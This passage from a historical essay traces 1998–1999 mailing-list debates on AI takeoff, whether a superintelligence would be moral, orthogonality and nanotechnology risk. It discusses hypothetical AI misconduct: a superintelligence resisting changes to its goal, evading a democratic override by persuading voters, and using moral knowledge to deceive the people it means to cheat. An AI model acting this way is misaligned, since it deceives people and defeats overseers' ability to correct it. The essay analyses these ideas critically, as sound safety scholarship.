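Most of the debate was about whether a fast takeoff would happen, and very little was about whether anyone would survive it. Benford worried mainly that "outraged humanity" would attack those who had moved on to superintelligence. Bostrom mentioned that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values its makers had not intended. His example was a machine that turned the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. Yudkowsky declared that his first loyalty was to the Singularity, not humanity, which led to a much longer argument that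 December about whether a superintelligence would be moral.

Vinge gave the clearest warning. He told More that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. In his response to Sandberg, he described the case that worried him most, a hard takeoff during an arms race. Two countries have military programmes to build a superhuman mind, and each believes that whoever finishes first will win for good. As the race comes down to its last hours, they spy on each other with better and better technology, and both take very big risks. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

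This story depends on the speed of the takeoff. If the leader gained only a modest advantage each year, the other side could catch up or negotiate, and neither side would have much reason to gamble everything in an afternoon. Sandberg gave some reasons to expect a slower takeoff. He thought any project would have rivals and early prototypes around it, and that a small group would lack the specialists needed to get far ahead in every field at once. He guessed that the smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy. But Vinge had ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, although he hoped for a different one.

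### Why Hanson gave up

Hanson conceded defeat on 16 September, four days before the debate was due to end, in a post titled *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998) that began "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to go with it. Now it seemed to him that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhumans did. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but he did not treat them as part of the concept and was not willing to defend them. Hanson complained that Drexler did much the same with nanotechnology.

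The complaint was fair, because Vinge's message that day put a very hard takeoff first without explaining why. Hanson had designed the debate around a single thesis, but Vinge had never claimed to have a theory to defend. He preferred to compare several scenarios and look for signs of which one was coming true, and he had warned the commenters that his conjectures did not all fit together.

The other participants had not kept to the plan either. Hanson had hoped that limiting the discussion to Vinge's version of the Singularity would prevent it from becoming an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was busy and had only noticed the Singularity, not invented it. He wanted to discuss "*Earth's* Singularity", an event that would happen in a particular way whatever anyone meant by the word, rather than the concept in Vinge's mind that Hanson was asking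 about. This is a reasonable approach to a forecast, but it meant that whenever Hanson criticised one argument for a fast takeoff, someone could offer another.

Two days after Hanson's concession, Yudkowsky posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and others, and each describes it in the terms of his profession. The parody ends, "And they are still debating." Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. Greg Burch responded more seriously, suggesting that nobody could be precise about the Singularity until they understood intelligence better. Hanson disagreed. He thought there were plenty of workable definitions, and that people with strong intuitions about the Singularity had not tried to express their intuitions in those terms.

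### The rematch in 2008

Ten years later Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it again in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Much of the disagreement was the same as in 1998. Hanson still held that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community, and Yudkowsky still thought that a mind able to rewrite itself was different from anything that had come before.

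Hanson had a much better example by then. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He then asked why Douglas Engelbart had not done this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart's project was close to a real trial of the person-and-workstation takeoff that Clemmensen had predicted in 1996, and no takeoff happened.

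Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools never improved the minds using them. He compared an AI to the arrival of human brains, which did take over the world. This was a change from 1998, when he had called all such analogies worthless.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also separated the speed of a takeoff from the question of who would benefit. In 1998 they had mostly argued about how fast the world would change. Now they asked whether many projects would advance together or one could get far ahead of all the others, which they called a local takeoff. Hanson said the leader's advantage grows if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs because information leaked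 more easily, and he expected such leaks to help in future. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement.

The argument over local takeoff gave Hanson and Yudkowsky a reason to discuss safety, which had been marginal in the debate with Vinge, because the goals of one AI matter enormously if it might overtake everyone. Hanson at first used "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominated the rest. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that an AI could be more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly if it valued people's happiness and did not kill them or order them about. The book ends with "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 on how an AI takeoff might proceed. He named it after a branch of economics, Hanson's field.

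## December 1998: would a superintelligence be moral?

In December 1998 Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky's reasons for putting the Singularity ahead of humanity. They argued from 4 to 7 December in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" (the Borg are a collective mind in *Star Trek*). Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would discover the true morality and act on it, so its builders should not give it human values. Bostrom thought it might know what was good but not care about doing it.

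Two days before Bostrom joined in, Paul Hughes (not the sociologist James Hughes) had told Yudkowsky that he would choose his own survival over logic every time. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that survival was evolution's goal, and that anyone who put it first was embracing "genetic puppet strings". He wanted a goal that came from pure logic. He thought goals could be correct or mistaken, and compared choosing the wrong one to hallucinating.

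### Yudkowsky's argument

Another subscriber asked to see the logic, and Yudkowsky set it out on 3 December. He started with an agent that has no goals. Either at least one goal is really worth pursuing, or none is. If none is, all actions are equally worthless, so the agent has no reason in that case to choose one over another. It can therefore act as if some goal is worth pursuing, without knowing which one.

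Let p be the probability that something matters, and let V(A) and V(B) be the worth of actions A and B if it does. The expected worth of A is p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0, and likewise for B. The difference is p × [V(A) − V(B)], so as long as p is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action is better.

Yudkowsky then added two claims about the world, which he called very probable but too complex to justify in the post. The first was that a superintelligence is the best way to find out what matters. The second was that it would try to work out the correct goals and act on them. It follows that building a superintelligence is worthwhile whatever the correct goals turn out to be.

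The argument also assumes that moral questions have answers that are the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion, and that nobody yet knows them. Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved that such answers exist. Finney pointed out that any program for ranking actions could count as a moral system, and asked what would make one of these infinitely many systems the absolute one. Yudkowsky said he didn't know, and that he couldn't explain what made one description of the world "real" either. He said, and meant literally, that it would take a superintelligence to figure this out.

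In a passage that Paul Hughes quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not propose to exterminate humanity himself, but was willing to accept that extermination might be ethically correct. He would leave the decision to superintelligence even if he knew it would kill everyone.

### What people already know

Bostrom began on 4 December by attacking the premise that nobody knows the objective morality. People may not know it in detail or with certainty, he wrote, but probably everyone on the list knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some simple moral truths, they can use them to judge the Singularity. Bostrom felt pretty sure that waiting would be right if postponing the Singularity by a year would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it.

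Yudkowsky would say only that torture for fun was "not right", with a probability of at least 90 per cent. He allowed that intense experience might be the ultimate good, or that the torturer's joy might count and the victim's pain might not. He thought these possibilities unlikely enough that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he feared that human morality in general was mistaken, as human beliefs about the shape of the Earth had once been.

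Bostrom answered that a person can know something without being certain of it, and that his argument worked just as well with probabilities. In a short post on 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) took this to mean they were "basically in agreement". He was conceding more than he seemed to realise, because someone who is 90 per cent sure that torture is wrong already has some moral beliefs, and can also make a reasonable guess about whether killing everyone would be wrong.

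Yudkowsky also refused to wait because he expected humanity to wipe itself out in the meantime, probably with nanotechnology. Apart from that risk, he did not care morally when the Singularity came, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. Bostrom accepted that the risk was a valid consideration, but he thought a delay of a year or two might still be worthwhile if it gave the builders time to improve the AI's goals.

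Yudkowsky didn't think the builders should choose those goals. He wrote that if letting people survive really was moral, a superintelligence would see this and be bound by it, but if the reasoning was wrong, it would not be bound and should not be. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if such minds were not bound by morality at all, but he saw no way to find out except by trying it.

### Knowing what is good and wanting it

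Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could tell good from bad, but whether it acted on this knowledge would depend on how much weight it gave to morality when it made plans. He therefore thought its builders should give it strong moral drives, and presumably link them to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

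An AI that could predict what a conscientious person would do in any situation could use the same knowledge of morality for very different goals. If its goal were to be good, it could use the predictions as a guide, but if its goal were to make money, it could use them to win the trust of people it meant to cheat.

Yudkowsky's argument needs a reason why the second version could not exist, or would stop wanting money once it was clever enough. The only reason he had given on 3 December was that he didn't see anything else for a superintelligence to do. Paul Hughes suggested the Borg as a counterexample, since their technology is far ahead of ours and their ethics contradict ours. The Borg come from a television series, so they aren't evidence about real minds, but they show that it is easy to imagine advanced technology combined with ethics opposed to ours.

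### Could the builders get it right?

On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the builders chose the wrong values, or if the values they programmed into the AI conflicted with its own conclusions. He said the AI might try to remove the source of the conflict, and that he would rather be in another galaxy when it did.

Yudkowsky then asked Bostrom to define "human". An AI with orders to preserve humans might have too rigid a definition, under which an uploaded person no longer counted. Such an AI would forbid uploading, and might even stop people from doing anything about their boredom. They would then live for trillions of years, "endlessly screaming". Yudkowsky preferred a quick death, and thought that people who tried to write values into an AI would inevitably create hells of this kind. Mistakes in the first version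 would either cancel out or grow as the AI developed, and if they grew, he had no idea where the AI would end up. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of answers.

Yudkowsky estimated a 1 per cent chance that constraints on an AI could bring about "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. People who enhanced their own intelligence would need the same constraints, unless someone banned enhancement. He thought that having to impose lasting constraints on people too would reduce the chance by another factor of 100, to one in 10,000.

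By themselves these numbers support Bostrom, because anyone who wants to live should prefer a 1 per cent chance of paradise to certain extermination. Yudkowsky's argument works only if failed constraints often lead to something worse than death. Suppose extinction is worth 0, paradise +100 and the screaming future −100. If a tenth of the failures end in screaming, the attempt is worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.099 × 100, or about −9, and extinction is better. If only one failure in a thousand ends that way, it is worth about +0.9. Yudkowsky thought such an outcome was inevitable and Bostrom thought the risk was "pretty slim", but neither explained how he reached his estimate.

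Bostrom had also said that people would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans and allowed them to upload, whether or not the superintelligences were moral. Yudkowsky said this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil". This is hard to reconcile with his premise that nobody knows the objective morality. Without knowing the correct answer, he could not be certain that protecting humans differs from it, though he could fairly say that it would be wrong to override that answer with a guess. In January 1999, Yudkowsky stated his allegiance more bluntly when comparing mortals with superintelligent Powers: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them".

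### Bostrom's plan

On 7 December Bostrom (1998) restated his proposal as two steps. The builders would first define a moral system that placed great value on people's survival and on their gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He thought the definition did not have to cover every case, because a superintelligence could work out how people had intended it to apply. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the builders got it wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked."

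He suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the AI's other laws, to guard against the screaming future. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom wanted to latch on to it before it picked up speed and get into the driver's seat.

Bostrom's point about intentions is a good answer to part of Yudkowsky's nightmare. A superintelligence would not misunderstand what people meant by "human" and forbid uploading as a result. But by Bostrom's own distinction between knowing and wanting, an AI could understand exactly what its makers had meant by a badly written rule and still follow it as written. It would correct the rule only if it already cared about their intentions, so the builders would have to get that desire right without the AI's help. Bostrom did not explain how to turn the desire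 into code.

The democratic clause has a similar weakness. It still requires a definition of "human", which Yudkowsky had asked him for, and now one of "human descendants" too. It also requires an AI that wants to obey the vote. An AI with some other goal could satisfy the clause by persuading the voters to agree with it.

Bostrom also argued that people were entitled to favour human survival, even if doing so was slightly immoral, simply because they wanted to live. He thought it was too much to ask them to plan their own martyrdom. Humans who refused to upload might waste some resources, but he thought the universe had enough. He also argued that if human life turned out to have great moral value after all, allowing a superintelligence to destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did, so protecting people was a form of "moral insurance".

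This was his best reply to someone who claimed not to know what was right. A superintelligence that later finds it made a mistake can still change course if it has kept people alive, but it may not be able to if it has killed everyone. Keeping people alive does use resources, and a morality under which every wasted star was a terrible loss might not allow that. But Yudkowsky had no grounds for thinking that this was the true morality.

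When Bostrom first mentioned controlling a superintelligence by programming the right values into it, he added that they should not discuss the idea now. Yudkowsky answered, "Let's. Please. Now." Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper on the subject over the Christmas holiday. He does not seem to have published one at the time.

### If there is no objective morality

Yudkowsky meant his argument to work even if there was no objective morality, because that possibility cancelled out of the calculation. In January 1999 James Ganong asked him how he knew that an objective morality existed. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know, but that his best course was to act as if one existed, since the alternative was to believe in his own prejudices.

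Bostrom returned to the argument on 25 February 1999 with two objections. The first was that someone who knows nothing about objective values has no reason to look for them, because for all they know, the search itself is the worst thing anyone could do. If the search is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, its expected value is zero, the same as doing nothing. Preferring the search therefore requires some opinion about what is valuable. Yudkowsky could answer that a superintelligence would do what was right once it had found out what that was, which makes success good whatever the values are. But this answer relies on his claim that the superintelligence would act on what it found, which Bostrom had disputed in December.

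Bostrom's second objection was that rationality means acting on one's current preferences. A person who has considered the long-term consequences and would still rather play the video game *Duke Nukem* than spend a lifetime searching for objective values is not being irrational. This undermines the zero in Yudkowsky's calculation, because even if there is no objective morality and actions have no objective worth, people still care very much which ones they take, and most would rather not die. Yudkowsky had told Paul Hughes that if there were no real answers, his own were as good as anyone's, but that would also make everyone else's answers as good as his.

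If the search finds no objective morality, Yudkowsky's AI would have no correct goals to adopt, and what it did next would depend on accidents of its design. Bostrom's AI would keep protecting people, since it needs only values that people actually have. But people disagree about values, and without an objective morality there may be no correct way to decide whose values to write into it.

### The orthogonality thesis

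In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On a graph with orthogonal (perpendicular) axes, a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. According to the thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently in the same way.

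In 1998 Bostrom claimed only that a superintelligence might lack moral motivation, which is narrower than the later thesis that it could want nearly anything. He had thought it unlikely that anyone would build even his park-bench machine from the debate with Vinge. Yudkowsky's view was close to the opposite of the later thesis. In February 1999 he told Bostrom that in a certain kind of formal goal system, posthumans would find their own goals through logic, "totally independent of what goals they start with".

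The thesis is about which minds are possible. It implies that a superintelligence could be indifferent to people despite its intelligence, but not that the first one will be.

Both sides of the argument had precedents. In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) collects earlier ideas about dangerous machines, several of which resemble those in the thread. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give intelligent machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is close to Bostrom's plan. In 1982 Good suggested that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy, which is close to Yudkowsky's. An earlier version of the screaming future appears in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines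 ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructed the old argument from memory because he found his early writing too painful to reread. The reconstruction closely matches the post of 3 December 1998. He now thought he had treated value as a kind of substance, with "life is meaningless" meaning a quantity of zero. That possibility would drop out of a comparison between choices just as well if every outcome were worth 100. He had also assumed, without noticing, that "right" meant whatever would compel any mind to act. Bostrom had pointed to this problem when he distinguished recognising the good from being moved by it.

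In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, however, Yudkowsky traces his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored that preference. People with such preferences would also have a reason to oppose his project and support another one. He therefore began to work out what morality an AI could fall back on if it found no objective one. His doubt is very close to Bostrom's objection about present preferences, although the post does not mention Bostrom.

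Friendly AI therefore began as a backup plan. By 2000 Yudkowsky was using the term on the list, where he argued that an AI would not turn selfish because it had not evolved. In June 2001 he published a long design for a benevolent AI, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, the backup made it easier for him to question his old view, because being wrong no longer meant the end of the world. He could admit a 10 per cent chance of error, then 20 per cent, but this meant he never had to rethink everything at once. He gave up his 1999 idea of an open-source Manhattan Project for AI, but he still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. Even in 2002 he had not ruled out that the original plan could have worked. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates his full realisation to late that year.

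In December 2004 Yudkowsky had given a different explanation of the original mistake on another mailing list, SL4. He wrote that he would have been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" even if people on the Extropians list had not "bugged" him about it. He blamed his parents and others who had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and said that arguing against it had led him to make the opposite mistake about AI. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on his own memory of his childhood.

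### Bostrom's 2003 paper

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote about what a superintelligence should want. He kept the main idea of his two-step plan, that the designers must choose the machine's first motivations, and proposed friendliness as its top goal, citing Yudkowsky's design. In 1998 he had emphasised human survival, but here he wanted the benefits to reach all humans and probably many other sentient creatures. He also warned that the machine's builders might make it serve only themselves.

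The paper goes further than the December posts in describing what could go wrong. A superintelligence might have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom no longer found it hard to see how this could happen, since well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake. They might also create a false utopia that had permanently lost something essential to human life.

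Bostrom also answered Yudkowsky's worry about what values an AI would end up with as it developed. Suppose an AI's top goal is X and it considers changing itself to want Y instead. After the change it would no longer work for X, so the change is a bad idea by its present standards. A friendly AI would therefore try to stay friendly. Bostrom restricted this argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and recommended building them that way. But by the same reasoning an AI would protect a mistaken goal, so builders have more reason to get the first version right. The argument is also harder to apply to today's leading AI systems, because their developers train them on data instead of writing down a top goal.

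Bostrom also kept a large part of Yudkowsky's old proposal. He wrote that where ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning can find, a superintelligence would find them better than people could. Its makers could ask it to estimate what they would want if they had more time, memory and intelligence, or to work out what they had meant by a request. Yudkowsky had expected this research to supply the machine's goal, but in Bostrom's version the machine does the research because it already has a friendly goal.

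Bostrom had moved towards Yudkowsky's view on timing. In 1998 he had stressed the case for waiting a year or two, but in 2003 he argued that a superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, and that the safest course was to build one "with great care, as soon as possible". The two later wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), which includes a section on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence.

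## March 1999: would nanotechnology kill everyone before AI arrived?

In December 1998, Bostrom suggested that the Singularity might be worth delaying, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity would probably destroy itself in the meantime. The list discussed this answer in March 1999, in a thread called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)". Yudkowsky feared nanowar (war fought with molecular machines) and grey goo (self-copying machines that run out of control and consume the environment). He wanted someone to build a superintelligence before either happened, even though it might kill everyone too. Den Otter thought superintelligence was a much greater danger. He wanted to delay it, leave for Mars and upload himself.

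### From promise to threat

In a letter of November 1996, Yudkowsky expected superhuman minds to arrive long before molecular machines became familiar. By about the end of 1998 he expected nanotechnology to come first, and he told Billy Brown that he was hurrying AI mainly "to beat the nanotechnologists". He saw no point in trying to slow them down, because he thought that would only give the technology to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a company working on molecular machines. Brown found grey goo implausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, would have more parts than a space shuttle. He therefore expected progress in small steps, with no group far ahead of the others.

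In *Major Technologies*, posted on 5 January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. Researchers would naively publish their methods, and somebody would reduce the Earth to goo. The same technology might also build a computer powerful enough for a seed AI, but the AI would need months of debugging, and he did not think the world would last that long. He therefore hoped for a "quick kill", an AI that succeeded before nanotechnology was ready. He also suggested that laboratory researchers work in threes and take the best truth tests available, and that the equipment ideally be kept on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon.

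Brown replied that the Foresight Institute had thought carefully about preventing grey goo. Yudkowsky answered the same evening that defensive machines might stop an accident but would lose to military ones every time. He also thought nuclear deterrence would not carry over to nanotechnology, because a country could develop the weapons with less warning, do more damage with a first strike, and gain more by using them. A nuclear power that felt threatened might then attack while it still could. Brown thought even a nuclear war would only set industry back a couple of decades, after which the Singularity would come anyway. Yudkowsky asked everyone on the list, whatever they thought of the Singularity, "not to deliberately start a nuclear war". In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy brought similar worries about nanotechnology and intelligent robots to a wider public in *Wired* (Joy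 2000).

### The race in dates

In March, Yudkowsky put dates on the race, which den Otter quoted in his reply of 25 March.

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanowar | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| A seed AI becomes superhuman | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 |

The 2006 date was for Elisson, the AI Yudkowsky was designing. He gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of surviving, "probably less". On his realistic dates, AI would arrive more than five years too late, so he was counting on either a very successful AI project or a late nanowar. Waiting for a human to become the first Power would mean another twenty years of danger.

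Yudkowsky called it a "fifty-fifty coinflip" whether the Powers would treat people well, but he thought this chance was about ten times larger than the chance of all other happy outcomes combined.

Yudkowsky gave no calculation for this in the post, but in July he explained the coin flip. Like Robbins in 1996, he asked why hungry superintelligences had not already eaten the Earth. He also reasoned that if superintelligences were kind in a way people could understand, they should have sent robots to help, and none had come. He therefore felt unable to favour either answer. Den Otter gave one of Robbins's answers, that humans might be the first to get this far, in which case the absence of visitors is not evidence of how a superintelligence behaves.

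A year later Yudkowsky argued for haste on the grounds that people would have to face the danger from AI sooner or later, and the sooner they did, the less chance something else had of killing them first. This argument assumes that waiting does nothing to make AI safer. In July 1999 he had treated the chance of a friendly superintelligence as "absolute", something nobody could raise. Bostrom had already disputed this in December, arguing that a year or two of extra work might improve the AI's goals. If such a delay raised the chance of a friendly AI from 50 to 80 per cent but added a 10 per cent risk of a fatal nanowar, the chance of survival would rise from 50 to 72 per cent.

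### Den Otter's ranking

To den Otter, nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people". He compared a superintelligence to God and a nanowar to "monkeys with fancy toys". He considered any Power other than himself an unacceptable threat, whether it had started as a machine or a human, because nobody could predict it and everyone would be at its mercy. He would rather have no Singularity than one that produced such a Power, and thought a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

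He had been urging the list since at least February to work on uploading instead of AI, arguing that survival comes before every other goal. Yudkowsky had replied that by this standard Newton should have given up physics for alchemy, which looked at the time like a better route to immortality.

In August 1999 den Otter argued that humanity could survive nanotechnology. Nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the bomb was invented, he said, and even a full-scale one would leave most people alive. He thought a fully autonomous replicator would require advanced nanotechnology, so people would probably be moving into space before anyone could build one. Those still on Earth could fight goo with defensive goo and small nuclear weapons. Many would die, but he expected a malevolent AI to kill everyone. His case was reasonable, though fifty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence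 about nanotechnological weapons, which Yudkowsky said would undermine deterrence.

The two men's conclusions follow largely from these estimates. In an invented example, the chance that a nanowar comes first is 40 per cent if people hurry to build AI and 80 per cent if they wait for uploading. People survive only if they avoid or live through a nanowar and the first Power then treats them well.

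| Chance that a nanowar kills everyone | Chance of a good AI | Chance of good uploads | Survival if people hurry AI | Survival if they wait for uploading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 46% |

The first row is close to Yudkowsky's view and the second to den Otter's. In the third row, a nanowar is usually survivable and an AI is as trustworthy as an upload, so the choice hardly matters.

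### Who should go first?

Michael Lorrey thought den Otter's rule would prevent anyone from ever uploading, because each person would have to stop every other Power from getting there first, yet "someone has to be first". He thought it was "all a matter of trust" and proposed interviewing the candidates with lie detectors. He also wanted them to swear something like an oath of office, since he considered being a god an office too.

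Den Otter said he trusted no one. He argued that candidates could fool the machines or bribe the investigators, and that the rich and powerful would have no reason to submit to the tests. Even a kind person might become a genocidal Power once their mind had changed enough. He suggested instead that a small group pool its money and brainpower, sign a contract and transcend at the same moment. He said he had no idea what would happen after that, but it "wouldn't be a human problem anymore".

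Yudkowsky considered this plan hopeless. He argued that an uploaded person who kept their old self would not want to kill everyone else. If Powers were hostile regardless of what they had started as, only the first would win, and he put den Otter's chance of being first at one in six billion, or one in a hundred at best. Everyone who reasoned like den Otter would sabotage everyone else, in what Yudkowsky called a "snake-pit". He thought uploading as a group would not help, because it was physically implausible to keep the members' minds growing at exactly the same rate. In 2000 he estimated that a member of a group of a thousand had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of benefiting.

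Yudkowsky (1999) made a better argument, about the order of inventions, in *>H: Upgrading*. He wrote that uploading needed such advanced hardware and software that one person in a laboratory could already use them to "either eat the world or write a seed AI". Anyone who wanted to be the first upload would therefore have to hope that nobody did either first. Den Otter admitted in August that the odds favoured Yudkowsky, but thought that a breakthrough in brain enhancement could change them, or that AI might turn out to be harder than expected. Yudkowsky had already said in April that enhancement took too long, since a major improvement would have to start in infancy, and that he was in a bigger hurry.

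Yudkowsky also disagreed that a human would be a safer first Power than an AI. He would not trust any mind unless he could see its source code, and he would trust Elisson over himself. He thought human minds were messy and that changing their design was likely to drive them mad. Den Otter objected that an AI would begin as a flawed human creation, so he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers. Yudkowsky's preference depended on an AI that people could read. Today's large language models would fail his test because he considers them too opaque.

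Brown doubted that one fast upload could overpower everyone. Yudkowsky expected the first upload to live through days or even years in each second. Brown answered that speed would not make the upload cleverer, and that too much speed would drive it mad from isolation. He thought a fast upload might do the work of a hundred people, which would not be enough to endanger the human race. He expected many uploads to exist before any of them worked out how to improve its own mind.

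### A refuge on Mars

Den Otter wanted a spacecraft that could take people out of danger and keep them alive for at least ten years, perhaps as part of a colony on Mars, where research on uploading would continue. Brown asked, "What good would that do?" He wrote that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and several million people if its technology is to advance. Den Otter replied that the colony only had to last a couple of decades, until uploading worked. He argued that a handful of people made the real innovations and that machines could do most of the other work.

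In *Space Colony Survival*, Brown (1999) estimated that a huge worldwide effort could put a few hundred people on Mars, with no long-term prospects. If launch costs fell dramatically over twenty years, the number might rise to a few thousand. The colony would still need at least a hundred times as many people and at least ten thousand times as much equipment. To close the gap, the colonists would need nanotechnology, sentient AI or a hundred times more wealth. But by the time either technology existed, the disaster they were fleeing might already have happened.

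Den Otter replied that people would flee only when nanotechnology had become dangerous, so by then it would be good enough to take along. Supplies could go ahead on unmanned flights, and a couple of hundred specialists would improvise as the crew of the Mir space station had done. They would try to move their minds into sturdier bodies, extend their lives and raise their intelligence. They would build a seed AI "and hope for the best" only if all this failed. As a last resort, the survivors would load their frozen colleagues into the main ship and send it towards whatever part of space seemed most likely to contain intelligent life.

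Den Otter's plan required a period in which nanotechnology could support a colony but nobody had yet used it as a weapon, and Yudkowsky expected the weapons to come first. The plan would also protect the colonists only from nanotechnology, which den Otter considered a smaller danger than AI. Brown pointed out that a "smart disaster" would build its own spacecraft and come looking for them. Den Otter could slow the AI builders on Earth before he left, but he would have little influence over them from Mars. In 2000, list members argued separately about whether to use force against AI laboratories.

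### Doubts about the whole discussion

Brown also wanted to hurry, but because every year of delay meant more people would die before anyone could cure ageing. He thought humanity had a very good chance of coping with advanced technology even without early AI, and he saw little danger in the Singularity. His reason for hurrying would apply even without the threat of a nanowar, but only if AI were fairly safe, and Brown offered little evidence of that beyond finding the frightening stories implausible.

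Sandberg complained that members were not checking their ideas against reality. He wrote that technology does not necessarily advance in jumps, and that when one group has a technology, others usually have it too or are close behind. Burkhead, whose term "calibration" Sandberg had borrowed, was ruder. He told members that they had no idea how bizarre the discussion looked to an outsider, and compared them to Scientologists. Yudkowsky agreed with Burkhead about Mars, calling the colony "fantasyland", but defended his own forecast. He said that no "mysterious protective field" stopped people from destroying themselves, and asked why, if the chance of disaster could be 1 per cent, it could not be 70 or 95. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks disaster is impossible, but it is not a reason to choose 70 per cent over 1.

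### What became of the dates

No nanowar had happened by 2015, and no seed AI had become superhuman by 2020. The earliest dates are harder to call wrong, since saying that something could happen in 2003 doesn't mean that it will. The 30 per cent estimate can't be judged yet either, because it covered surviving the Singularity as well as the years before it. AI has since advanced much further than molecular weapons or uploading, so the danger that was supposed to justify hurrying to build AI did not arrive first.

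In *The Plan to Singularity*, written around 2000, Yudkowsky aimed to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought this was the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He allowed that both AI and nanotechnology might develop more slowly. In October 2000 the new Singularity Institute guessed that its AI would become superhuman around 2008 or 2010. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) counts the prediction of near-term extinction among several that were wrong or overconfident, and says the danger from nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute. Yudkowsky was nineteen when he posted most of these estimates, but other people later gave money and work to a project based partly on them.

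*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a more careful argument about the order of inventions, which Bostrom made in 2002. He thought that if superintelligence came first, it could shorten the time between dangerous replicators and good defences against them, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is a reason to prefer that superintelligence come first, and it doesn't depend on predicting when either will arrive, but it doesn't settle how much risk to take to get that order. The post itself satirises taking too much risk. Its author multiplies 10^52 future lives by a 10^-40 chance of saving them, prices the resulting trillion lives at $3,000 each, concludes that the world should spend $3 quadrillion on hurrying friendly AI, and then asks for a million dollars a year.

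## 2000: would an AI turn selfish?

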